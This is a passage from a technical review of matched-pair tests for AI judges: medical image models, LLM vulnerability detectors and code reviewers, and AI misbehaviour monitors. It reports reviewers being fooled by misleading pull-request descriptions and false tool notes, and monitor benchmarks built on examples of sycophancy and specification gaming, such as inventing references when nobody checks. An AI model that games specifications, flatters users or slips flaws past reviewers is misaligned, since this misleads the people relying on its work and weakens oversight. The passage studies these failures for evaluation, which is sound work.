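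The same caution applies to older results on commercial models. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) compares accuracy on Italian medical questions with the real image and with a blank one. With the blank image, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, while that of GPT-5-mini, Gemini and Claude fell by 2.4 to 8.5. The paper treats GPT-4o's drop as the strongest evidence of reliance on the image, but it could also mean that GPT-4o is worse at guessing from the text. GPT-5-mini had the highest accuracy with the real images, 88.0%, and its small drop mainly shows that most of the questions could be answered from their text alone.

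*MIRAGE* found the same on six widely used benchmarks, where four frontier models of late 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. *MIRAGE* also describes a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, trained on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

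### Comparison with radiologists

Lotfinia and colleagues also had two radiologists answer 200 of the questions, half of them about findings that were present. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored 50% to 73%. With this even split, J is one less than twice the accuracy, which gives 0.72 and 0.64 for the radiologists and at most 0.46 for the systems.

The gap was mostly in false alarms. The four systems that use the image caught 73% to 95% of the findings, which is similar to the radiologists. But they answered Yes for 40% to 49% of the X-rays without the finding, a false alarm rate 14 to 35 percentage points higher than either radiologist's. The comparison isn't quite even, since the radiologists saw the X-rays at more than twice the resolution in each direction. The answers counted as correct also came from software that reads radiology reports, not from a new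 reading of the images.

In a separate set of 80 X-rays, every finding asked about was present, so the correct answer was always Yes. Three board-certified radiologists scored 81%, 74% and 59%. LLaVA-Med-7B, which answers Yes to everything, scored 100%, and MedGemma-27B-text, which was given none of the X-rays, scored 84%. A developer could truthfully report that both models outperformed all three radiologists.

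### Choosing the replacement image

A swap is most informative when the new image reverses the correct answer. If the tester picks another patient at random and a share p of the patients have the finding, the correct answer changes with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when half the patients have the finding but only about 4% when 2% do. When a finding is rare, random swaps would therefore barely distinguish a model that judges every image correctly from one that always gives the same answer.

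Even with the right label, the images may differ in many other ways. Researchers have tried several ways to make the two images more alike:

- *ModaLens* (2026) tests models that receive a written report as well as an X-ray. In 3,180 of its 3,199 cases the replacement is another X-ray of the same patient, where possible one with different findings. Build and long-term devices are then more likely to match.
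- *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses "hard negatives". Software searches for an image that looks similar to the original but has a different correct answer.
- Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, edits the image itself, so that the two versions differ only where the lesion was.

*ModaLens* gives the rates at which models changed their answers when a finding's label changed and when it stayed the same. The researchers could not detect a difference between the two rates, no matter how they treated uncertain labels. Like Mistral-Small-4-119B, these models may have been reacting to the new image rather than to the finding. They also had a report to rely on, so the result is hard to compare with that of a model that has only the X-ray.

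### Frontier models and erased lesions

All eight systems in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues are open, and the largest has 119 billion parameters. Gurram's November 2026 test covers nine leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of Gemini 4. The images include colonoscopies, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and brain scans. Software erased the lesion from each image and filled the gap with plausible tissue. For a control image, it erased a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion in place. This matters because a model might react to traces of editing rather than to the missing lesion.

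The nine models detected 83% to 89% of the real lesions, but they also reported 41% to 62% of the erased ones. Gurram's main measure, which is J for noticing that the lesion has gone, is the share of erased-lesion images on which the model reports no lesion or refers the case to a doctor, minus the same share for the control images. The nine models scored 0.27 to 0.47, so they do use the image, but they often answer Yes when the question names a lesion that has been erased.

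Some of those Yes answers may be reasonable, because erasing a lesion can leave other signs of the disease behind. Two trainee physicians looked at a sample without knowing which images had been edited and reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. The evidence is clearest for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings support the claim that the polyp was gone, but the frontier models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

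Gurram trained a much smaller model, MedScope-4B, on edited images of this kind. It reported 1% of the erased polyps and scored 0.76 over all image types. But on a new group of patients it found none of 48 collapsed lungs. An early stage of its training had included only four images of that condition. After Gurram retrained it with more patients who had collapsed lungs, it found 53 of 100.

### Checks that cannot replace a swap

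Swapping images requires labels and extra queries. Researchers have tested four easier ways to tell whether a model has used the image, but none of them is reliable.

**Stable answers when the wording changes.** A careful judge should give the same answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?". In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings of them. The share of answers that changed with the wording, which they call the flip rate, ranged from 3% to 37% across nine models.

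For three of the models, they also replaced the X-ray with a plain grey image. MedGemma-27B had the lowest flip rate, 9.4%, but kept 85.0% of its answers without the X-ray. The smaller MedGemma-4B had a flip rate of 18.2% and kept 66.4%. A model that always gave the same answer would have a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate may only mean that the model has a firm default. A high flip rate isn't evidence that the model uses the X-ray either. The third model, CheXagent, had the highest flip rate, 28.1%, and still kept 71.2% of its answers without the X-ray.

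Rewording can also interfere with the scoring. When Lotfinia and colleagues shortened their question, LLaVA-Med-7B mostly returned nothing, and all the answers their program extracted were No. The program had taken them from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number".

Some methods ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on seven small open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the curve of 0.56 to 0.58. If a model takes its answer from the wording of the question, it will give the same answer each time.

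Wu and colleagues did better by measuring how much the probability of an answer changed when they removed, blackened or degraded the image. A score trained on those changes reached 0.74. Removing the image can therefore help predict which individual answers are wrong, even though the overall loss of accuracy is hard to interpret.

In the same study, the models' average confidence was 0.87 with the real image and 0.90 with a random image from the same benchmark, while accuracy fell from 76% to 56%. The models gave the same answer in both conditions 62% of the time, but about half of the answers would have matched by chance, given how often the models answered Yes in each condition.

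Lotfinia and colleagues compared the correct answers that changed when the marked region was blacked out with those that did not. In all four systems that use the image, the answers that changed had lower confidence. For Qwen3-VL-32B, confidence averaged 82% for the answers that changed and 94% for the rest. This is partly to be expected, because an answer close to the threshold is easier to change. But it means that selecting the most confident answers would tend to select those that depend least on the marked evidence.

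**Firmness under challenge.** A doctor who has seen a fracture should be harder to talk out of the diagnosis than one who has guessed. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a frontier model is likewise firmer when it has seen the image. The test used 60 questions from the Italian state examination for physicians, covering heart tracings, CT scans, skin photographs and other images. The model answered each question once with the real image and once with a white rectangle of the same size, and the researchers then challenged the answer.

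Asking only "Are you sure?" overturned 62.5% of the answers given with the real image and 51.8% of those given with the blank one, so the answers based on evidence were, if anything, easier to overturn. A false claim that three specialists disagreed overturned 94.4% and 98.1%, respectively. These figures are little help in comparing the two conditions, because almost every answer changed in both. The study is also small, with one main model. Still, the result for the milder challenge rules out a detector that relies on blank-image answers being easier to overturn.

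The model's own comments on the image were no better as a safeguard. When the image was blank, its responses to 35 of the 60 questions included a note that the image was missing or unusable, but 29 of those responses still gave a confident answer. In one case, the model first declined to interpret an empty heart tracing, then described an irregular rhythm in the same image after the researchers asked whether it was sure.

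Challenging the model can also make its answers worse. For 38 of the questions, the model had reliably given the correct answer both with and without the image. Over ten rounds of challenges, it changed 100 of its answers to these questions, 99 of them from correct to wrong.

### Reports in free text

Lotfinia and colleagues tested only yes-or-no answers, but they suggest extending their method to radiology reports. A report has no single answer to compare before and after a swap, so a tester could swap the X-ray, use software to extract the findings from both reports, and calculate J separately for each finding.

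An older study compared existing cases instead of swapping images. In *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to list the conditions visible in 300 chest X-rays. They then grouped the X-rays by the conditions actually present and compared the model's lists between groups. If the model uses the images, it should list fluid in the lungs more often for patients who have it.

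The conditions in the radiologists' reports differed strongly between the groups, as they should. The researchers detected no difference between the groups in GPT-4o's lists (p = 1.00). They also checked 12 pairs of common conditions one at a time, and in 7 they could not rule out that the model named a condition independently of what the patient had.

This is strong evidence of poor reading, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o ignored the images. The other 5 pairs did show some dependence. The p-value of 1.00 is also suspiciously high. The test statistic was 66, while a value around 144 would be normal for a model that ignores the image. One likely reason is that patients with two conditions belonged to both groups, which makes the groups look more alike.

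To locate the fault, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the true conditions and asked it only to write the report. Its F1 for the conditions rose from 0.12 to 0.88, so the main problem was reading the X-ray rather than writing the report. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so this result isn't evidence about current models, but the same test can be run on any set of labelled reports.

If a model receives one X-ray and writes that the heart is "unchanged since the previous examination", the comparison can't have come from the input. The model has copied a kind of statement that is common in its training reports. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-RG4*, found comparisons with earlier scans, mentions of past procedures and similar statements in 55% to 92% of the reports from six older open models. After they used a language model to remove such statements from the training reports, their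 own model produced them in 1.5% of its reports. This measure counts only statements that are impossible to infer from the input, so it misses stock sentences such as "the lungs are clear", even if the model writes them for every patient.

Repetition is a sign of such stock sentences. CT-CHAT writes the same normal report for more than a quarter of its chest scans. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues found that a single normal report made up 20.8% of the output of another model, SAMF, while the radiologists' most repeated report made up 0.8% of theirs. They also estimated how many different two-word phrases each source effectively uses, giving more weight to frequent phrases, and got 2,402 for the radiologists and 271 for SAMF.

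Varied wording doesn't prove that a model is judging the case. HULU-Med, a third model in the same comparison, effectively used 1,393 phrases, compared with CT-CHAT's 392. Yet its average F1 for the findings was almost the same as CT-CHAT's, and it detected only 6% of the rarest quarter of findings.

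## Comparing flawed and repaired code: tests on code reviewers

Program code allows a closer match than X-rays, because swapping one X-ray for another usually changes the patient as well as the finding. Programmers often repair a security flaw by changing only a line or two, and the project's history keeps both versions. A tester can show a model each version on its own and ask whether it is vulnerable. The two versions have nearly the same length, style and purpose, so a model that judges by any of these will give the same answer for both.

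Most of the tests below take their pairs from PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from real projects. Its test set has 435 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version, which share at least 80% of their text. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) shows a pair from the multimedia program gpac, in which the function uses a number to pick an entry in a table. The vulnerable version rejects numbers above 255, and the patched version also rejects negative ones.

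### The four outcomes of a pair

A model can get both versions right, flag both as vulnerable, clear both as benign, or reverse them by flagging the patched version and clearing the vulnerable one. It catches the flaw in the pairs it gets right and in those where it flags both versions. It raises a false alarm in the pairs where it flags both and in those it reverses. With n pairs,

catch rate = (right + both flagged) / n

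false alarm rate = (both flagged + reversed) / n

and subtracting the second from the first gives

J = (right − reversed) / n

A default answer, whether to flag or to clear, adds nothing to J because the pairs where the model flags both versions cancel out and the pairs where it clears both never enter the formula. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) call J the net score in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, and Fang, Ding and colleagues (2026) call it the vulnerability prediction score in *AEGIS*.

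Many papers rank models by the share of pairs they get right, without subtracting the share they reverse. But a model that flags each function with probability q, whatever the code, gets q(1 − q) of the pairs right by luck and reverses the same share. A coin toss has a J of zero but gets 25% of the pairs right, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested.

Fang and colleagues suspect that a habit of flagging can also inflate J, because a model that flags most functions rarely reverses a pair. But such a model also rarely gets a pair right by luck, and the two effects cancel. Their own system, AEGIS, has a J of 0.136 and flags 37% of the patched functions, while ReVD, a model fine-tuned on PrimeVul, has a J of 0.156 and flags 58%. The difference in J amounts to 9 pairs out of 435, which could easily be chance. The choice between the systems depends more on how much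 harm a missed flaw would do, since ReVD catches 74% of the flaws and AEGIS 50%.

### Balancing the training data

If a model calls everything benign because most of its training examples were benign, an obvious remedy is to train it on equal numbers of vulnerable and benign functions. *VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this remedy on several models pretrained on code. One version of each model was trained on PrimeVul's natural mix, in which 4,862 of 175,797 functions (2.8%) are vulnerable. Another was trained on 3,789 vulnerable functions and the patched version of each. The table shows results for two of these models, followed by five methods that use GPT-4o without further training. J is calculated from the counts.

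| Model or method | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, natural mix | 5 | 37 | 386 | 7 | 0.161 | −0.005 |
| CodeBERT, balanced pairs | 0 | 435 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| UniXcoder, natural mix | 4 | 26 | 403 | 2 | 0.122 | 0.005 |
| UniXcoder, balanced pairs | 6 | 412 | 17 | 0 | 0.661 | 0.014 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 40 | 43 | 323 | 29 | 0.281 | 0.025 |
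| GPT-4o, GPTLens | 44 | 241 | 122 | 28 | 0.576 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, VulTrial | 81 | 179 | 125 | 50 | 0.563 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o, ConColl | 22 | 337 | 65 | 11 | 0.629 | 0.025 |
| GPT-4o, VulTriage | 147 | 207 | 52 | 29 | 0.691 | 0.271 |

Balancing the training data changed the default answer of CodeBERT, CodeT5 and LineVul without teaching them to recognise a repair. After training on the natural mix, CodeBERT judged both versions safe in 386 of the 435 pairs. After training on balanced pairs, it flagged both versions as vulnerable in all 435. Its F1 rose from 0.161 to 0.667, the score a model gets by always answering "vulnerable", while J stayed at zero. CodeT5 and LineVul flagged both versions in 434 pairs after the balanced training.

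The models probably found nothing that separated vulnerable functions from safe ones. In that case, the best they could do was give every function the same score, equal to the share of vulnerable functions in the training data. With the natural mix, that share is about 3%, far below a threshold of 50%. With balanced pairs it is 50%, so a tiny offset decides the verdict for every function. It is unclear why the offset was towards "vulnerable" in all four models.

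The pairs did contain something to learn, since a small classifier reached a J of about 0.2 on the 435 test pairs. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained it on the internal activations of much larger language models, using functions from the same training set.

After training on the natural mix, CodeBERT flagged 9.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test pairs and 10.1% of the patched versions, so its verdict doesn't help in deciding whether a flaw is still there. It may still have learned which kinds of function tend to need repairs, which would help someone decide where to look first.

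VulTriage, the best method in the table, gives GPT-4o a description of the function's structure, examples of known kinds of flaw, and a summary of what the function does. It got 147 pairs right and reversed 29. Its F1 of 0.691 is only slightly above the 0.667 for flagging every function as flawed, so F1 reflects little of the difference between a method that recognizes many repairs and one that recognizes none.

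Lbath and Amini could not reproduce that result with GPT-4o. When they ran VulTriage's published code on three newer open models, J was 0.07, 0.08 and 0.18.

### One model, two defaults

GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, but the five methods show that a default may have little to do with the model itself. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o cleared both versions in 74% of the pairs. In ConColl, which passes uncertain cases on to further rounds of review, it flagged both in 77%. ConColl's F1 score is more than twice as high, but with both methods GPT-4o judged both versions correctly in 11 more pairs than it got both wrong, so J is 0.025 for each.

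*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 language models on 200 single functions from PrimeVul. Going by the paper's figures, 104 of these were vulnerable, so always answering "vulnerable" would score an F1 of 68.4%. Only four models scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 93% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged about 87% of the benign ones, for an F1 of 68.1%. DeepSeek-V3 caught 16% and flagged about 10%, for an F1 of 25.2%. J, the share of vulnerable functions caught minus the share of benign ones flagged, was about 0.06 for both.

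In the same study's test on 200 pairs, GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of the pairs right, far more than other papers report. The best method in the VulTriage table got 34%. The difference is probably because Gao and colleagues put both versions into one prompt and asked for a pair of labels, so the model could compare them and look for the one with the extra check. On single functions, GPT-4.1 was right only 59.8% of the time.

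The paired test may have another problem. GPT-3.5-turbo got 13% of the pairs right and reversed 48%, but a model that was guessing should do both about equally often. One explanation is that the versions usually came in the same order and the model tended to flag whichever came in one position. A fixed order could just as easily inflate other models' scores, so testers who show both versions together should shuffle them.

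The format also changed which answer was the default. Llama-3.1-70B flagged about 83% of functions when it reviewed them one at a time. When it reviewed the flawed and repaired versions together, it flagged only about 20% of functions and cleared both versions in 60% of pairs. A test of the default is therefore valid only if it uses the same prompt and format that the reviewer will use.

### Newer models

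Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven models one function at a time, using the same prompt for all of them. The next table shows the results on 1,000 pairs from several sources, including PrimeVul. The shares don't always add up to 100% because of rounding and answers without a clear verdict.

| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.667 | 0.217 |
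| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.628 | 0.158 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.661 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.590 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.524 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.608 | 0.026 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 because it flags nearly everything. Across all combinations of these models and six benchmarks, F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions (rank correlation 0.86), but had almost no correlation with the share of pairs the model got right (0.16).

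Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models in the test. But Qwen also reversed 11.2% of the pairs, compared with 1.9% for Opus. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones puts Opus ahead, as one would expect, though Opus notices fewer repairs than its general ability might suggest.

Cichoń and Dmitruk also ran 61 open models with up to 36 billion parameters. In 37 of all 68 models, J was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Most of these models still varied their answers. But 64 of the 68 gave both versions of a function the same verdict more often than they would have if they had judged each version independently. The verdict therefore depends mainly on the text that both versions share. Mistral-Small-4-119B, whose answers changed with a new X-ray but not with the finding, had a similar fault.

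Seven models with extra security training did no better, with J between −0.03 and 0.04. The models tested also included "abliterated" ones, which have had the internal direction associated with refusing requests removed. The removal shifted the default answer towards "vulnerable" in some model families and towards "benign" in others, but J stayed within 0.035 of the original model's in seven of eight cases.

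Reasoning before answering can have the same kind of effect. Liu and Gao tested a DeepSeek model with and without reasoning on 187 PrimeVul pairs. Reasoning raised the share of functions it flagged from 36% to 69%. The share of vulnerable functions it caught rose from 45% to 78%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from about 27% to about 60%. J was about 0.18 in both conditions, so reasoning made the model flag more functions without making it better at telling the versions apart. A larger DeepSeek model, also with reasoning, flagged 79% of the functions in a smaller sample.

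The older code models trained on the natural mix called most functions benign, while many recent language models tend to answer "vulnerable", possibly because a request to look for vulnerabilities implies that there are some to find. Vulnerable functions are rare in real code, so most of the alarms from a reviewer with this default would be false, and people might soon stop reading them.

### Accepting and rejecting ordinary code

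A more basic part of code review than security is checking whether code does what its description asks. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five language models on this using more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a faulty one.

Jin and Chen compared three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program. They count correct code as the positive class, so their "false negative rate" is the share of correct code that a model rejects. The table gives results for two models on HumanEval, one of their three sets of tasks. J is the share of faulty programs rejected minus the share of correct programs rejected.

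| Model and prompt | Faulty code accepted | Correct code rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 0% | 58.5% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation and fix | 0% | 73.2% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | 2.4% | 26.2% | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with explanation | 1.2% | 34.1% | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with explanation and fix | 0.6% | 36.0% | 0.63 |

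On all three sets of tasks, all five models wrongly rejected code more often when asked for an explanation and a fix than when asked the plain question. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. On HumanEval, it slightly reduced wrong rejections for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small 3.1.

The longest prompt prevented GPT-4o's few wrong acceptances but nearly tripled its wrong rejections. Suppose 5% of the programs a team submits are faulty. With the plain question, a rejection from GPT-4o would raise the probability of a fault to 16%. With the longest prompt, the probability would rise only to 7%, so the team would learn very little from the rejection.

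The order of the steps makes this result less surprising. The longest prompt asked for the verdict first, so the model could not use its written explanation to reach it. But the model did have instructions that described further work only for code that fails. Jin and Chen's result is therefore evidence against asking for a verdict and then a justification, but it doesn't show that reasoning before the verdict would have the same effect.

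Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections by their main complaint. In almost half, it was a general claim that the logic was wrong or incomplete, often without an example that anyone could check. In another 14%, it was based on a requirement that was not in the description. Complaints about style and speed were rare. Such reviews sound specific even though the code works, so it helps developers to ask for an input that makes the program fail, then run the program on it.

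The best J in this table is far higher than any model reached on PrimeVul when shown one function at a time. The tasks here are short and self-contained, and the model can compare the code with a stated requirement. They are also public and well known, so the models may have seen the solutions during training.

### Review comments and pull requests

A reviewer can also default to comments that would suit almost any change. Gao and colleagues asked their 26 models to comment on real code changes in ten languages. GPT-4o then graded each comment's similarity to a human reviewer's comment on a scale from 1 ("completely unrelated") to 5, where 2 meant loosely related. Every model averaged between 1.3 and 1.6, and GPT-5 scored lowest, below GPT-3.5-turbo.

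These low grades are weak evidence that the comments were generic. Gao and colleagues point out that the human comments were often shallow, and that a detailed comment about a different problem earned little credit. A more informative test would be to attach each comment to a different code change and grade it again. If the grades barely fell, the comments would have little to do with the code.

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which includes their own description and comments. A reviewer may rely on these instead of the code. Liu and Gao cite work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who wrote misleading pull-request descriptions, refined them over several attempts, and got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past AI reviewers used in production.

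In a more tightly controlled test of a related weakness, Liu and Gao gave models a vulnerable function together with notes from a program-analysis tool. In one version the notes were true, and in another they falsely stated that the missing safety check was present and cited a line number. With the false notes, the share of vulnerable functions caught fell from 75% to 64% for one DeepSeek model and by 19 percentage points for two other recent models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3.

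False notes claiming that a patched function still lacked a check did much less harm. None of the eleven model configurations became significantly less accurate, and some improved. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of these false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually have refuted both.

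The models apparently investigate when they read a note about a problem, but often stop investigating when they read that all is well. This is dangerous in a code reviewer, because programmers tend to describe their own changes as safe. A matched-pair test can cover this case by giving the flawed and repaired versions the same reassuring description.

### Does a single function contain enough to decide?

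The main objection to PrimeVul is that some of its questions can't be answered from the function alone. A function that copies memory without checking the length is safe if all the code that calls it checks the length first. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a manual inspection by Risse and colleagues, who found that many functions are vulnerable only because of how the rest of the program calls them. A careful judge who sees only the function might reasonably give the flawed and repaired versions the same verdict.

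Even a judge who cannot be sure whether the code is vulnerable should find the version with the added check somewhat safer, and so should score the two versions differently even when giving them the same verdict. *PatchCon* (2026) criticises the usual measures for not testing whether a model scores the vulnerable function higher than its repaired version.

Cichoń and Dmitruk ran this test on six open models, using the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score. The vulnerable version scored higher in 45% to 55% of the pairs, about the same as guessing. They then trained a simple classifier on the same models' internal activations, and it ranked 81% to 82% of the pairs correctly. On pairs where both versions had the same length, it ranked 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier that counted words and symbols.

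So the text of the function contains a usable signal that the models' answers mostly fail to reflect. But the classifier responds to code that patches add, so it may partly have learned to recognize repairs rather than the flaw itself.

Lbath and Amini tested the objection more directly by removing context. Their classifier's prompt normally includes the function, its callers, a description of the project's security risks and other material. Removing the project context lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, and removing everything but the function lowered it by 1.9, but neither drop was significant. They expect context to matter more for flaws that span several functions, which PrimeVul's short functions rarely test.

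Missing context may partly explain the low scores, but supplying it has not yet produced high scores. AEGIS, the system built by Fang and colleagues, can follow data through the whole project, yet its J is only 0.14.

Wrong labels also limit the score any judge could get. *VulValidate* (2026) describes an audit of 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in PrimeVul and two other collections. AI agents rebuilt the old programs, wrote inputs meant to trigger each flaw, and ran the versions from before and after the repair. They confirmed 20,510 labels, corrected 6,819 and could not settle the rest, so a quarter of the labels they settled were wrong.

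If the supposedly vulnerable version in a pair is actually safe, a perfect judge calls both versions safe and the pair adds nothing to J. If a quarter of the vulnerable labels were wrong, a perfect judge would have a J of 0.75. Half of the 1,000 pairs used by Cichoń and Dmitruk came from flaws that someone had reproduced by running the program. Even if all the vulnerable labels in the other half were wrong, a perfect judge who had enough context would score about 0.5, more than twice the best result in their test.

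### AI audits that find real flaws

Although these results are poor, AI agents have recently become able to find vulnerabilities in real software, as Lbath and Amini note. These agents run analysis tools, explore the surrounding code and test their hypotheses before reaching a conclusion.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. An agent that suspects a flaw can write an input that should trigger it and run the program. If nothing happens, the agent can drop the suspicion, so a strong tendency to suspect flaws wastes time but doesn't necessarily lead to false reports. The audit in *VulValidate* worked this way, although its agents started with functions that were already labeled and had a known repair. Two experts reviewed a random sample of the results and supported at least 90% of the confirmations.

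Extra steps alone are not enough for a detector to reliably tell flawed code from repaired code. Lbath and Amini ran two multi-step detectors, VulTriage and VulAgent, on three recent open models. The detectors took from about two minutes to an hour and a half per function, and J ranged from 0.04 to 0.18. A direct verdict from one of these models was no better than chance, even with all the context in the prompt.

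A list of real flaws found by an audit is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't show how many flaws the agents missed. A team that lets a model approve every change needs to know how many the model misses. The team can find out by collecting flaws it has already repaired, giving the reviewer the old and new versions of the code separately in the usual format, and subtracting the number of pairs the reviewer gets backwards from the number it gets right.

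## Testing safety classifiers and misbehaviour monitors on matched cases

Researchers can test code reviewers on matched pairs taken from existing bug fixes, but they have had to build their own pairs to test models that check other AI systems.

A *guard model* screens the requests people send to an AI system and the system's replies. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), guards read the request, the whole reply, or each piece of the reply as the system writes it. They label the text safe or unsafe, and some also use the label "controversial" or name a category of harm, such as violent crime. A misbehaviour monitor is usually a general language model instructed to act as an auditor. It reads a task and another AI system's work on it, sometimes including that system's reasoning, and reports whether the system misbehaved.

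### How the pairs were built

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, built 1,505 pairs, or 3,010 samples. Each pair has one request and two responses, one with misbehaviour and one without. The pairs cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

- *Safety and permission violations* (586 pairs) are mostly programs with security flaws, plus some harmful answers to harmful questions.
- *Sycophancy and bias* (481 pairs) covers responses that follow a false hint in the request, such as a user's claim to be certain of a wrong answer. The researchers kept only cases where the same model had answered correctly without the hint.
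- *Specification gaming* (438 pairs) means exploiting a loophole in how the work will be judged instead of doing the task. In one example, the request mentions that nobody will check whether the references are real, and the bad response invents them.

Both responses in a pair answer the same request, so a monitor that reacts only to the hint or the loophole will flag both, which does not raise its J.

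The labels have two weaknesses. For the harmful questions, they are based on which of two replies people preferred, and the preferred reply may only be the less harmful one, so some apparent false alarms may be correct. In the sycophancy pairs, the bad response always ends in a wrong answer, so a monitor could do well by checking the answer without recognising sycophancy.

### Cautious or unresponsive

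Yang and colleagues tested 22 models. Most, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were cheap enough to run on large volumes of work. Miss rates ranged from under 0.1 to about 0.7. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (correlation −0.54).

That correlation has two possible explanations. The monitors might be equally skilled but have different thresholds, so that some are more cautious about flagging than others. Or they might ignore the case and flag different shares of everything. In that event the false alarm rate would always be one minus the miss rate, and the correlation would be −1. To separate the two, the tester needs both error rates for each monitor:

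J = 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate

Suppose two monitors each miss 70% of the misbehaviour. If one has a false alarm rate of 2%, its J is 0.28, and it is 15 times as likely to flag a bad response as a good one. It flags few responses, but its flags depend on the case. If the other has a false alarm rate of 30%, its J is zero, and its flags carry no information.

The 22 models fall between these two examples. Yang and colleagues fitted a trend line in which the false alarm rate is about 0.49 − 0.42 × the miss rate. On that line, a monitor that misses 10% of the misbehaviour has a J of 0.45, and one that misses 70% has a J of 0.10. Flags also become less reliable as the miss rate rises. At a 10% miss rate, a flag is 2.0 times as likely on a bad response as on a good one, but at 70% it is only 1.5 times as likely. A higher threshold can also lower J, but it normally makes each flag more reliable.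 The monitors that miss the most are therefore more cautious and, on average, also worse at telling good work from bad.

A monitor can also err mostly by flagging harmless cases in one category and mostly by missing violations in another. DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of the safety violations but flagged 47% of their harmless counterparts. On sycophancy, it missed 33% of the violations and flagged 21% of the harmless cases. Its J was similar on both, 0.52 and 0.46, so the main difference was in how readily it flagged, which pooled error rates would hide.

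### Asking for quoted evidence

One way to make a monitor examine the case is to require it to quote the passage that shows the misbehaviour. Yang and colleagues compared a prompt that requested only a verdict with one that also required quotes, a category and a severity for anything flagged. The table gives the overall results for four monitors.

| Monitor | Missed: verdict only | Missed: with quotes | False alarms: verdict only | False alarms: with quotes | J: verdict only | J: with quotes |
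|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% | 0.31 | 0.44 |

All four monitors missed less when they had to quote evidence, but three of them raised many more false alarms, and their J fell. Only Qwen3-14B improved on both counts. Performance often dropped most on safety violations, where Gemini's misses fell from 6% to 1% but its false alarms rose from 40% to 66%. Yang and colleagues suggest that monitors over-interpret text that is easy to quote.

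The longer prompt led to more false alarms even though it told the monitor to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient. Other features of the prompt may explain the increase. It widened the target to anything that "could degrade safety or reliability", and its output format put the verdict before the quotes, so the monitor could not base the verdict on the quotes. Jin and Chen's longest code-review prompt also put the verdict first and produced more false alarms. Neither experiment tests a monitor that collects its evidence first.

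Adding labelled examples to the prompt had less effect on J for most monitors. It cut GPT-4o-mini's misses from 36% to 18% but raised its false alarms from 32% to 48%, leaving J almost unchanged at 0.34.

### Training on one kind of misbehaviour

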